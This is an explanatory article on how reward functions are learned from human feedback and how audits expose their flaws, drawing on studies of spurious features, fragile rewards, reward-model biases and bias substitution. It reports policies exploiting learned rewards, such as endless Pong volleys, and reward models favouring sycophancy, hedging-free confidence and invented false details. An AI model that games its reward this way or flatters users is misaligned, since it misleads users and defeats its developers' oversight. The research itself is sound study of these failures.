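# Can Better Reward Learning Make Auditing of Learned Reward Functions Unnecessary?

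## What is a learned reward function, and why would anyone audit it?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number for what it did, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brings higher numbers. The reward function is the rule that assigns a single number to a state of the world, an action, or a written response to a question. The policy is the system's rule for choosing what to do. In a self-driving car, the policy turns camera images into steering and braking, while the reward function might add points for distance covered and subtract many for a collision.

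Rewards arrive over many steps, so training aims to maximize their total. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) gives the standard definitions. The return of a sequence of events is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest possible expected return, and a policy's regret is how far its expected return falls below that. If the best possible driver averages 100 points a trip and a given policy averages 85, the policy's regret is 15. These points must come from the true reward, which tracks what people want, because a policy can have zero regret under a faulty reward function and still drive into a wall.

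### Learning a reward from people

In a board game the result supplies the reward, but most useful tasks have no such built-in reward, as Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg. Someone would have to define a well-scrambled egg as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone. Reward learning replaces the handwritten rule with one inferred from human demonstrations, comparisons or other feedback. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating the "what" from the "how". A neural network learns a reward function from evidence about what people want, and an agent learns how to achieve it through reinforcement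 learning.

Demonstrations are the classic source of data for learning a reward function. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. This reverses ordinary training. If a good driver slows down near a school, for example, the task is to find reward functions under which slowing down is the best choice.

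The inference can be wrong even when it fits the data well. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) imagine a system that learns a reward for driving by watching people. An indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever a driver brakes, so the system learns to assign positive reward to braking when the indicator is on. The light accompanies good braking on every recorded trip, but the drivers are braking for other reasons, such as a pedestrian in the road. A feature like the light, which accompanies good outcomes in the training data but isn't what makes them good, is called a spurious feature.

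The example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), where the flaw is in a policy that copies human drivers directly. In a near-photorealistic driving game, a copying policy that could see the car's recent path predicted held-out human driving better than one that could not. But when it drove, it went about half as far (145 against 269) and collided nearly twice as often (6.5 times against 3.4). De Haan and colleagues interpret this as the same mistake of treating a correlate as a cause. The flaw makes a copied policy drive badly, but in a reward function it becomes part of the target for every policy later trained on it.

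Learning from demonstrations also requires someone who can perform the task, which is hard when the robot has many joints and a very non-human body. Christiano and colleagues instead asked people to compare clips of the policy's behavior. Their system ran three processes at once: the policy acted in a simulator, a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and marked the better clip in each pair, and a neural network adjusted its reward estimates to fit the choices so far. The policy trained on the latest estimates. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, a simulated hopping robot could do repeated backflips and land upright. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to scores mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing.

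### From choices to numbers

The usual way to get from choices to rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, the model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 50%. A gap of 1 in A's favor raises it to 73%, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Only the difference matters, as Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, so adding 100 to every reward changes none of the predictions.

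Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty over the whole data set. The penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the option the person chose. A gap of 2 in the right direction gives a penalty of 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong direction gives 2.13. The model allows for human inconsistency, since a gap of 1 implies that about 27 comparisons in 100 will go the other way. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, because people occasionally make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

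The formula does not include people's reasons for their choices. If people tend to pick the longer of two answers, the network can lower its penalty by rewarding length, whether or not people chose those answers for their length. Lambert mentions length bias among the method's unexpected problems.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies reward learning to language models. Lambert describes three steps: train a model that can answer users' questions, collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them, then train the language model to get high scores from the reward model. The reward model is usually a language model too, with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a whole response. In the last step, the language model being trained writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

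Best-of-n sampling uses the same scores but doesn't change the language model. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), it and reinforcement learning are the two typical ways to optimise a reward model's score. The system generates n responses to a prompt and shows the user the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. Developers can also train the language model further on the highest-scoring responses, commonly generating 10 to 30 or more candidates per prompt. Lambert calls this variant rejection sampling.

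RLHF is now one of several methods used at this stage of training. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert lists it beside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits problems whose answers a program can check. The learned reward model is still used for style and preferences that are hard to quantify, where there are no correct answers to check it against. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the learned function as a surrogate that practitioners tacitly assume has the same optimal policy as the true reward. The survey adds that this assumption is somewhat questionable, because the function is fitted to make accurate predictions about pairs but is then used to train an agent.

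### Different rewards, same behaviour

Having the same optimal policy is a much weaker demand than having the same numbers. Anyone who wants to call a learned reward function wrong has to reckon with this. Multiply every reward by 3 and the best course of action stays the best. A less obvious change, potential shaping, has the same property. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number (a "potential") to each state, and replace the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

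R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a car can get home by a bridge or a tunnel. Either route takes two steps, and there is no discounting. Let Φ be 2 at the start, 0 at the bridge, 9 in the tunnel and 0 at home.

- Original reward: bridge 0 + 10 = 10, tunnel 0 + 6 = 6.
- Shaped reward: bridge −2 + 10 = 8, tunnel 7 − 3 = 4.

The bridge still wins by 4 under the shaped reward, even though the tunnel is nine points ahead on the first step, so the first step alone is misleading. Shaping lowers both totals by 2, the potential at the start. The potentials in between cancel, because the shaping term adds each one on arrival and subtracts it on departure.

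In the general version, given by Jenner and colleagues, shaping changes the return over T steps by γ^T·Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the task never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term for the last state goes to zero, and no policy can influence the first state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states that the value of every policy, good or bad, therefore shifts by the same amount, which leaves their ranking and regret unchanged. The original theorem, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), also includes a converse. Any transformation other than positive scaling and shaping may lead to worse policies unless one assumes more about the environment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem and corrects a common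 gloss on it. Single steps around a loop can carry positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its discounted total by repeating the loop.

In practice, the scale of the rewards can matter. Doubling all rewards turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 2, which raises the Bradley-Terry probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred from 73% to 88%, though best-of-n sampling would still pick the same response. RLHF also commonly adds a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and if that penalty stays fixed, doubling the rewards makes it relatively weaker.

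Michaud and colleagues point out that the size of a numerical change to a reward function is a poor guide to its effect on the optimal policy. Multiplying every output by a large constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it a great deal, even when the numerical difference is tiny. An audit that counts numerical discrepancies will therefore raise false alarms and may miss the discrepancy that matters.

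### The 2020 claim

An audit, in the sense that matters here, is an examination of a reward function after it has been learned, to see whether it reflects what people want. The case that Michaud and colleagues make for it is short:

1. For many real tasks nobody can write the reward function by hand, so a system has to learn it from people.
2. Current techniques may produce reward functions that fail to reflect what those people prefer, for instance by relying on spurious features.
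3. So, "absent significant advances in reward learning", it is important to be able to audit what the system has learned.

Their own experiments, on small grid worlds and Atari games, turned up learned rewards that depended on surprising features of the environment.

Why not simply train a policy and watch it? Partly because of timing: they would like to know about a bad reward function before training a policy on it, and certainly before deploying one. There is also a problem of diagnosis. When a trained policy misbehaves, the reward function may be wrong, or it may be fine and the training may have failed to find a good policy for it. Watching the policy often leaves that unclear. (They also expect reward functions to be easier to understand than policies, which is a separate argument.)

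The third step is a conditional which states that audits matter if reward learning does not advance. It doesn't follow that audits would stop mattering if reward learning did advance. Similarly, "unless someone rebuilds this bridge, lorries must be weighed before they cross" leaves open the possibility that a rebuilt bridge might have a weight limit of its own. In ordinary speech, the sentence does hint that rebuilding would make weighing unnecessary, and a reader of the 2020 paper could fairly take a similar hint. But the paper gives no argument that advances in reward learning would make audits unnecessary, and it doesn't specify which advances would be enough. Its conclusion drops the condition and calls for ways of verifying learned reward functions so that developers can deploy advanced systems safely.

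### How an audit could become unnecessary

An audit looks for errors that would otherwise do damage. It is unnecessary if there are no errors, if the remaining errors are harmless, or if something else catches them in time, but someone also needs good reason to believe that one of these conditions holds. Even a perfect reward function needs checking if nobody can tell it apart from a flawed one. Certainty is not required, however. Leike and colleagues think complete trust is both impossible and unnecessary, and they would settle for justified confidence that new systems are better aligned than current ones.

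Leike and colleagues give the clearest statement of the hope that there will be no errors to find. Their first assumption is that machines can learn users' intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy". They argue that most humans learn what others want, and that neural networks, given enough labelled examples, have already mastered fuzzy concepts such as the difference between cats and dogs. They concede that current networks do poorly on inputs unlike their training data, but regard this as compatible with the assumption. A sceptic will say that the dashboard light is exactly such an input. "Sufficiently high" accuracy also leaves room for a few errors, so the assumption is reassuring only to the extent that there are good reasons to think those errors are mild.

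Errors in a learned reward function can be mild. Scaling or shaping a reward function can change its values everywhere without changing which policy is optimal. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) studied a learner that assumes the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. They proved that the learner's policy performs close to the expert's under the expert's true reward, even if the algorithm never recovers that reward. Michaud and colleagues also saw a policy do well even though its reward function had learned the wrong rule. They attributed this partly to luck and described a changed environment in which the same function would fail completely.

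The remaining possibility is that something else catches the errors. Fresh human feedback during training might do so. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, the network captured only part of the true reward, and in the video game Pong the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless volleys. Gathering comparisons throughout training helped to prevent this kind of exploitation. Close study of behaviour might also catch errors. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, calls an audit non-negotiable because a reward score rises when a system games it and so cannot expose the gaming. But the audit it recommends examines logged behaviour, so it checks the policy and could in principle replace a check on the reward function. If such a safeguard worked, auditing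 reward functions might become unnecessary even without better reward learning.

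## What do audits find that ordinary test scores miss?

Reward models are usually tested for accuracy on comparisons held back from training. Each comparison has a better and a worse response, and the model passes if it scores the better one higher. This catches many errors, but it can miss a model's reliance on a spurious feature, because that feature often accompanies good outcomes in both the training and test data. Average accuracy can also hide an error that affects only one kind of question. Auditors therefore use inputs that separate features that normally occur together, or inputs that a test set is unlikely to contain.

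### Right numbers from the wrong rule

Michaud and colleagues began with a task simple enough that errors seem unlikely. An agent moves towards a goal block in a small grid, shown as an image of 11 by 11 grey pixels. In each episode, the goal is placed at random in the top left or the bottom right. The true reward is 1 when the agent reaches and covers the goal, and 0 otherwise. They trained a neural network to reproduce the true reward on the moves of an expert policy, which should give a more faithful result than inferring the reward from noisy human data. On moves in this grid, the network's output closely matched the true reward.

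The network receives an image from before the move and one from after it. Michaud and colleagues calculated how strongly the output would respond to a slight change in each pixel, and displayed the results as a saliency map. The true rule needs both images, because the "before" image shows where the goal is and the "after" image shows whether the agent now covers it. But the map showed that the output depended mainly on the "after" image. The researchers guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal is visible after the move and 1 if none is. This shortcut always agrees with the true rule in the original grid, because the goal disappears from view only when the agent is on top of it.

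To check the guess, they made images by hand that could not arise in that grid:

- With no goal anywhere, the network gave about 1. The correct reward is 0.
- With two goals and the agent on one of them, it gave about 0. The correct reward is 1.
- With many goals and the agent on one of them, it gave a large negative number. The correct reward is again 1.

The first two results match the shortcut, but the third does not, because the shortcut never outputs anything below 0. The third result suggests that the network lowered the reward further as more goals came into view. In all three cases, the output depended on visible goals, not on whether the agent had reached one. No test set from the original grid, however large, could have exposed this.

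Michaud and colleagues then used the same reward function to train a policy in a grid with two goals. The rewards were now wrong almost everywhere, at about 0 on a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Yet the policy earned nearly the same true return as one trained on the true reward. The network's output falls as more goals become visible, and one goal is visible when the agent stands on the other, compared with two when it stands anywhere else. Standing on a goal therefore still gives the highest reward. But if the grid also contained an object that removed every goal when touched, an agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to it, and its true return would be 0.

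Michaud and colleagues blurred one region of the screen at a time in two Atari games and recorded how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, the ball's position mattered most, which is sensible. In Seaquest, the score display mattered most. Seaquest updates the displayed score at the moment it gives the reward, so a network can predict the reward by checking whether the score pixels have changed. Breakout updates its display one step too late for that to work. When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Breakout predictions stayed the same, but the Seaquest predictions became much noisier.

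They also trained policies on the true and learned rewards, with and without the score on screen, and measured each policy's true return. The last column shows the true return of the policy trained on the learned reward as a share of the true return of the policy trained on the true reward.

| Game | Trained on true reward | Trained on learned reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
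| Breakout, score hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score hidden | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

Policies trained on the learned rewards all did much worse than policies trained on the true reward, but the size of the drop didn't match how sensible the saliency maps looked. The Breakout reward function had the sensible map, yet it did slightly worse, relative to the true reward, than the Seaquest function that depended on the score display. Even with the score hidden, the Seaquest function trained a better-than-random policy. The table doesn't report variation across training runs, so small differences may mean little. Still, the results support Michaud and colleagues' own caveat that a saliency map can show what a reward function depends on, but not whether that dependence will harm a policy.

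Some of the false alarms come from shaping, which can change every reward without changing the best policy. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, proposed removing the shaping before anyone looks at the reward. Their program searches for the potential Φ that makes the reward as simple as possible. One version minimizes the average size of the rewards, so that most steps show a reward near zero. Another minimizes how much the reward changes from one step to the next. The program only needs to query the reward function, so it works regardless of how the function was learned.

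In the example of the car that can go home by a bridge or a tunnel, the shaped rewards were −2 and 10 by the bridge, and 7 and −3 by the tunnel. With a better choice of potentials, they become 0 and 0 by the bridge, and 0 and −4 by the tunnel. The two sets of rewards are equivalent, but the second makes it easier to see that the tunnel is worse by 4.

In a 10-by-10 grid, Jenner and Gleave added several kinds of shaping, one of them random, to a simple reward, and their program recovered something close to the original each time. Rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations still looked noisy after processing, although the goal was somewhat easier to see in the ones learned from comparisons. This suggests that the learned rewards were not just shaped versions of the true one. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, the program likewise produced clean curves from shaped versions of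 the true reward but not from learned rewards. Jenner and Gleave conclude that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards.

### When only one policy can use the reward

Another common test of reward learning is to check how well the policy trained alongside the reward function behaves. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, that policy also produces the clips that people compare. If it behaves well, the reward function seems good. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested this inference by freezing the finished reward function and training a new policy on it from scratch. A program made the comparisons using a known true reward, so the researchers could measure exactly how well each policy did.

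The main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and varied the original policy's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. Each setting produced ten learned reward functions, and each of these was used to train five new policies. With more training, the original policy performed better but the new policies performed worse. Judging the reward functions by the original policy's performance would therefore have favored the ones least useful for training new policies.

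McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the clips are the cause. A well-trained policy produces mostly clips of good running, so the reward function learns little about bad running or the steps between bad and good. A new policy starts out running badly, so it gets poor guidance. They didn't see a similar trend in their grid worlds.

A related failure was clearer in one of those grid worlds, which has two rooms joined by a doorway and rewards the agent for staying in the inner room. The original policies rarely left that room, so there was little data about the outer one, where the neural network sometimes gave high rewards for no good reason. Some new policies did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. When McKinney and colleagues averaged the rewards of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as its original. The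 original policies performed about the same with one network or five, so no one could have told from their performance which reward functions were fragile.

These are small tasks with simple true rewards, and McKinney and colleagues warn that their remedies may not work on larger ones. Jenner and Gleave also point out that retraining can take a lot of computation in complex environments.

### Biases behind high benchmark scores

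Language models usually have no true reward to compare a learned one with, so developers rely on benchmarks such as RewardBench, a public collection of good and bad responses with a leaderboard. Two groups of researchers searched reward models that did well on such leaderboards for errors that the scores didn't show.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten reward models, nine of them from RewardBench's top twenty. They had each model score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Llama 3 models have only about 128,000 tokens and the Gemma models about 256,000, so the researchers scored every possible one-token answer and ranked the results from best to worst.

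One small Gemma-based reward model sensibly gave some of its highest scores to "LOVE" (4.56) and "wonder" (4.09). It gave some of its lowest to "killers" and "massacres" (both −9.31), but it scored "blacks" and "pathologist" almost as low (both −9.25). Christian and colleagues found that the reward models they studied systematically gave low scores to references to groups such as Black people, Jews and gay people. They suggest that this may be an unintended result of training the models to avoid harmful text.

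The models also overvalued common tokens, and their rankings differed widely, even between models from the same developer. Two reward models that both do well on a leaderboard are therefore not necessarily interchangeable. One-word answers are unlike most of what these models score in practice, but Christian and colleagues report similar biases in longer sequences of tokens. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) uses the same exhaustive search and traces some biases to pretraining, the stage before a model learns from human comparisons.

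In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) instead tested five reward models for specific faults. Four were near the top of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. The fifth, based on the language model DeBERTa, is older and much weaker. The table gives each model's benchmark accuracy beside four of the study's measurements.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 accuracy | Picks short correct answer over wrong one | Picks long correct answer over wrong one | Accuracy lost when correct answer is hedged | Sides with user's wrong answer |
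|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-8B (Llama) | 89.4% | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B | 85.4% | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 79.8% | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| Skywork-V2 Qwen 0.6B | 69.8% | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| DeBERTa | 26.4% | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |

The length test used school maths problems. For each problem, a language model wrote a correct answer, a wrong answer of about the same length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. Padding doesn't make an answer wrong, so a reward model should pick the correct answer equally often at either length. DeBERTa had the familiar bias towards long answers. The four newer models were biased against them, and Fein and colleagues think this happened because their developers had chosen training data to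 remove the bias towards length. The AllenAI model picked the correct answer 81.2% of the time when it was short but only 56.2% of the time when it was padded, which is not far above guessing.

The hedging test puts words such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. A wrong answer should score higher when hedged, because it is less misleading. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, Skywork-V2-8B gave the hedged wrong answer the higher score only 2.4% of the time. Across five models and four sets of questions, the hedged wrong answer scored higher more than half the time in only one of the twenty combinations. Hedging a correct answer also lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points.

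The last column measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The ideal rate of agreement is zero. The lowest was 23.7%, and it didn't belong to the model with the highest benchmark accuracy. The AllenAI model was ten points more accurate on RewardBench 2 than the smallest Skywork model but agreed with the wrong user more often, at 58.3% against 43.1%. (The comparison is a little rough because each model had its own set of questions.)

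An average can also hide a bias that appears in only one subject. When Fein and colleagues listed the possible answers in a sentence, Skywork-V2-8B's accuracy on maths problems differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last. On BigBench, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the difference was zero.

They also found that rewards varied with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. This effect was weaker, accounting for roughly 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average and between 4% and 16% for the language models with the strongest effects.

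A model with 89.4% accuracy can have such faults partly because the benchmark score barely responds to them. Fein and colleagues altered Skywork-V2-8B's internal calculations to reduce its bias against hedging. On MMLU, the share of cases in which the model scored a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one rose from 2.4% to 47.1%, but its RewardBench 2 accuracy only changed from 89.4% to 89.3%.

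The tests by Fein and colleagues have limits. Most use questions with a definite right answer, but reward models are often most needed for questions without one. The researchers also didn't train language models on these rewards to see which biases would carry over.

### Looking for biases that nobody has named

Someone has to think of length or hedging before testing for it, and few people would think of testing for extra spaces between words. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, built a system that proposes possible biases in plain language and tests them. They applied it to Skywork-V2-8B, which was then first on RewardBench 2. The search works as follows:

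1. A language model writes user questions on a chosen topic. Wang and colleagues used 20 topics, from Python debugging to conspiracy theories.
2. Six other language models answer the questions, and the reward model scores the answers.
3. A language model examines the answers and scores, and suggests features that are more common in high-scoring answers.
4. Another language model rewrites answers to add one suggested feature while changing as little else as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one.
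5. The system keeps the features that raise the reward most and please the judge least, asks a language model for variations on them, and tests again.

Wang and colleagues count a feature as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but the judge prefers the version with the feature less than half the time. They tested the surviving candidates on new questions, with rewrites by three different language models so that one model's writing habits were less likely to explain the result. Finally, they removed duplicates, kept only the features that people would consider undesirable, and tested those on questions they hadn't used before.

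This left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On the final test, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest candidate was putting three spaces between words, which turned up in questions about politics. It began with a typing error in one of the sampled answers:

| Round | Feature | Average change in reward | Judge prefers the version with the feature |
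|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model correctly penalised the first two features, so a search that stopped there would have found nothing wrong. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.41 means the reward model predicts a 60% chance that people prefer the version with triple spaces, but the judge preferred it 3% of the time. The bias appeared more often than not in topics that called for conversational text, but it wasn't universal.

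A more worrying bias appeared in questions about events that had never happened. The search found a feature that involved adding a made-up quotation from an official, which led Wang and colleagues to test by hand the broader feature of adding invented, subtly false details. These details raised the reward by 2.52 on average. That gap corresponds to a 93% predicted chance that people would prefer the version with the false details, but the judge preferred it only 15.6% of the time. Fein and colleagues found that the same reward model favoured wrong answers stated with confidence, so two different audits point to the same weakness.

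To find out how many biases the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted some of their own. They added a bonus to the reward for answers that opened with a word like "Sure", contained headings or contained lists. To stand in for a judge that disliked the feature, they used a copy of the reward model with a penalty instead of a bonus, and they added random noise to both. They checked whether the suggestion step, the third in the list above, would propose the planted feature. It could still propose the "Sure" bias when the noise was large compared with the bonus. Across the planted features, it did best when the feature was neither very rare nor very common in the answers. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain.

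The suggestion step can propose only features that appear in some of the answers it examines. Later rounds can add others, as they did with the triple spaces, but only by building on an earlier suggestion. Wang and colleagues think they probably didn't miss an obvious and widespread bias, but they don't claim to have found every bias.

The number of biases found this way also depends partly on what the judge and the researchers regard as a bad answer. For example, one of the 17 candidates is a suggestion that users see a mental health professional if a conspiracy theory is causing them distress, which some people would consider good advice.

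Searching for biases shows what a reward model favours across many answers, but not why it scores one particular answer above another. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to explain these differences. The explainer first learns from explanations written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Given a question and two answers, it suggests features that might account for the higher score. Another model then adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its reward, and removes it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its reward. Features that pass both tests become examples of good explanations for further training, which could make the explainer better than GPT-4o at this task.

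Training improves the explainers, though many of their explanations still fail. Across the three reward models that He and colleagues studied, 41% to 48% of the features suggested by the best trained explainers passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for an earlier method with a fixed list of features. The trained explainers also predicted preferences with 86% to 92% accuracy, compared with 75% to 79% for GPT-4o. Some of the failures may come from rewrites that changed more than the intended feature.

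An explanation can pass both tests without revealing an error. For example, a response's reward should fall if someone removes the correct answer from it. To find biases, He and colleagues therefore had to pick out the explanations that involved features seemingly unrelated to the quality of the answer.

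## How much does a clean audit prove?

If an audit finds a fault, good results on other tests don't undo that finding. Skywork-V2-8B, for example, gives higher scores to answers with invented details. A clean audit is harder to interpret, because the reward function may be sound or may have faults on responses that nobody tested. Yet anyone who hopes better reward learning will make audits unnecessary has to rely on clean results, since test scores are the usual evidence that a new method works.

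### Two sets of responses

The audit distribution is the set of inputs and responses on which someone tests a reward function. A benchmark fixes this set in advance. The policy-induced distribution is the set that arises after developers train a policy on the reward function. Training moves the policy towards whatever scores highly, so the second set can fill up with responses that are rare in the first. For example, few benchmark answers have three spaces between words, so a preference for triple spacing barely lowers a reward model's benchmark score. A policy trained on that reward model could learn to use triple spacing in every answer.

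*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examines what this gap means for repairing a reward model. Typically, someone notices that the reward depends on a spurious feature such as length, then uses the audit data to estimate how much the reward rises with length when the other tracked features stay the same. If it rises by 0.5 for every 100 tokens, the repaired reward is the old reward minus 0.5 for every 100 tokens. This arithmetic removes the estimated dependence on length exactly on the audit data, so the repaired reward will always pass a second check of the same kind on that data.

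To judge whether the repair helped, Lamparth and colleagues compare the policy trained on the old reward with the policy trained on the repaired one. They check whether the true reward has changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature has also changed.

| True reward after the repair | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
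| Stays the same | No effect | Bias substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Bias substitution (harmful) |

A repair can overcorrect by subtracting too much, which a smaller correction would fix. It can also overcorrect when the feature carried real information, as length does when longer answers are more complete. In that case, a smaller correction generally won't recover what the repair removed. The outcome can also depend on whether the audit data came from human or language model ratings, because the two may produce different corrections.

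### Same scores, different outcomes

In their central theorem, Lamparth and colleagues hold fixed the audit data, the reward model, the repair, the true reward and the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They prove that there are four starting models for which the repair produces four of these outcomes, one for each model: successful repair, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection. Any score computed from the audit data must be the same in all four cases because its inputs are the same, even if the testers know the true reward of every response in the audit.

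The starting model matters because of what this kind of training does. In the ideal case, the trained policy gives each response a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Training therefore amplifies high-scoring responses that the starting model already produces, along with any other features those responses happen to have.

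The proof uses normally distributed features and rewards that are weighted sums of features. In an invented example, the learned reward is length + confidence + accuracy, the true reward is accuracy alone, and β is 1. In this setting, rewarding length raises the average of every other feature by its covariance with length, which measures how much the two rise and fall together in the starting model's responses. The repair deletes length from the learned reward, which reverses that effect.

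| Starting model | Covariance of length and confidence | Covariance of length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful repair |
| B | −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

In model C, long answers tend to be less confident and more accurate, so deleting the reward for length makes the policy more confident and less accurate. If each feature has a variance of 1, average length falls by 1 in all four cases, so someone who watched only the length of the trained policy's answers would see the same improvement every time.

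The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show how common they are. It also assumes that the audit data stay fixed while the starting model varies. If testers drew their audit data from the starting model, the data would differ across models A to D, and testers might spot the difference. Standard benchmarks, however, use the same responses whatever model a developer plans to train. Even in a sample from the starting model, the responses that training will favour may be rare.

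Scores based on rankings also do not capture the scale of the rewards, which affects training but not rankings. A repair that rescales the rewards can therefore change the policy without changing the reward model's accuracy on any comparison.

### A length penalty in practice

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for bias substitution in real training runs. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on rewards from Skywork-V2-8B for 600 steps with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each reward and ran each setting with four random seeds.

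| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer comes with higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty changed length as intended. Neither accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, nor the policy's tendency to give in to users changed by a statistically significant amount. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the repair a success. Without the penalty, stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage, not ordinary training on this reward model.

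A length penalty could plausibly discourage hedging. Fein and colleagues had already found that Skywork-V2-8B gives hedged answers lower scores. With a length penalty added, dropping a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" raises the reward both by removing a hedge and by shortening the answer. Lamparth and colleagues also argue that a length penalty discourages hedging, and they classify the result as harmful bias substitution.

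That label fits their definition, because a spurious feature moved and the true reward, with factual accuracy as its proxy, fell. It's less clear that the change in confidence caused the drop in accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Some of that drop may have come from the penalty leaving less room to answer, which would have lowered accuracy even if confidence had not changed. The experiment also covers one small policy, one reward model and one training method. But the targeted measure improved while the policy got worse, and that matters more than the mechanism for judging what a clean audit proves.

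A second experiment tested repairs that other researchers had published. One, a calibration method by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve to the relation between length and reward, then removes that trend from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models. When they pooled all the prompts in AlpacaEval, a set of general user requests, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

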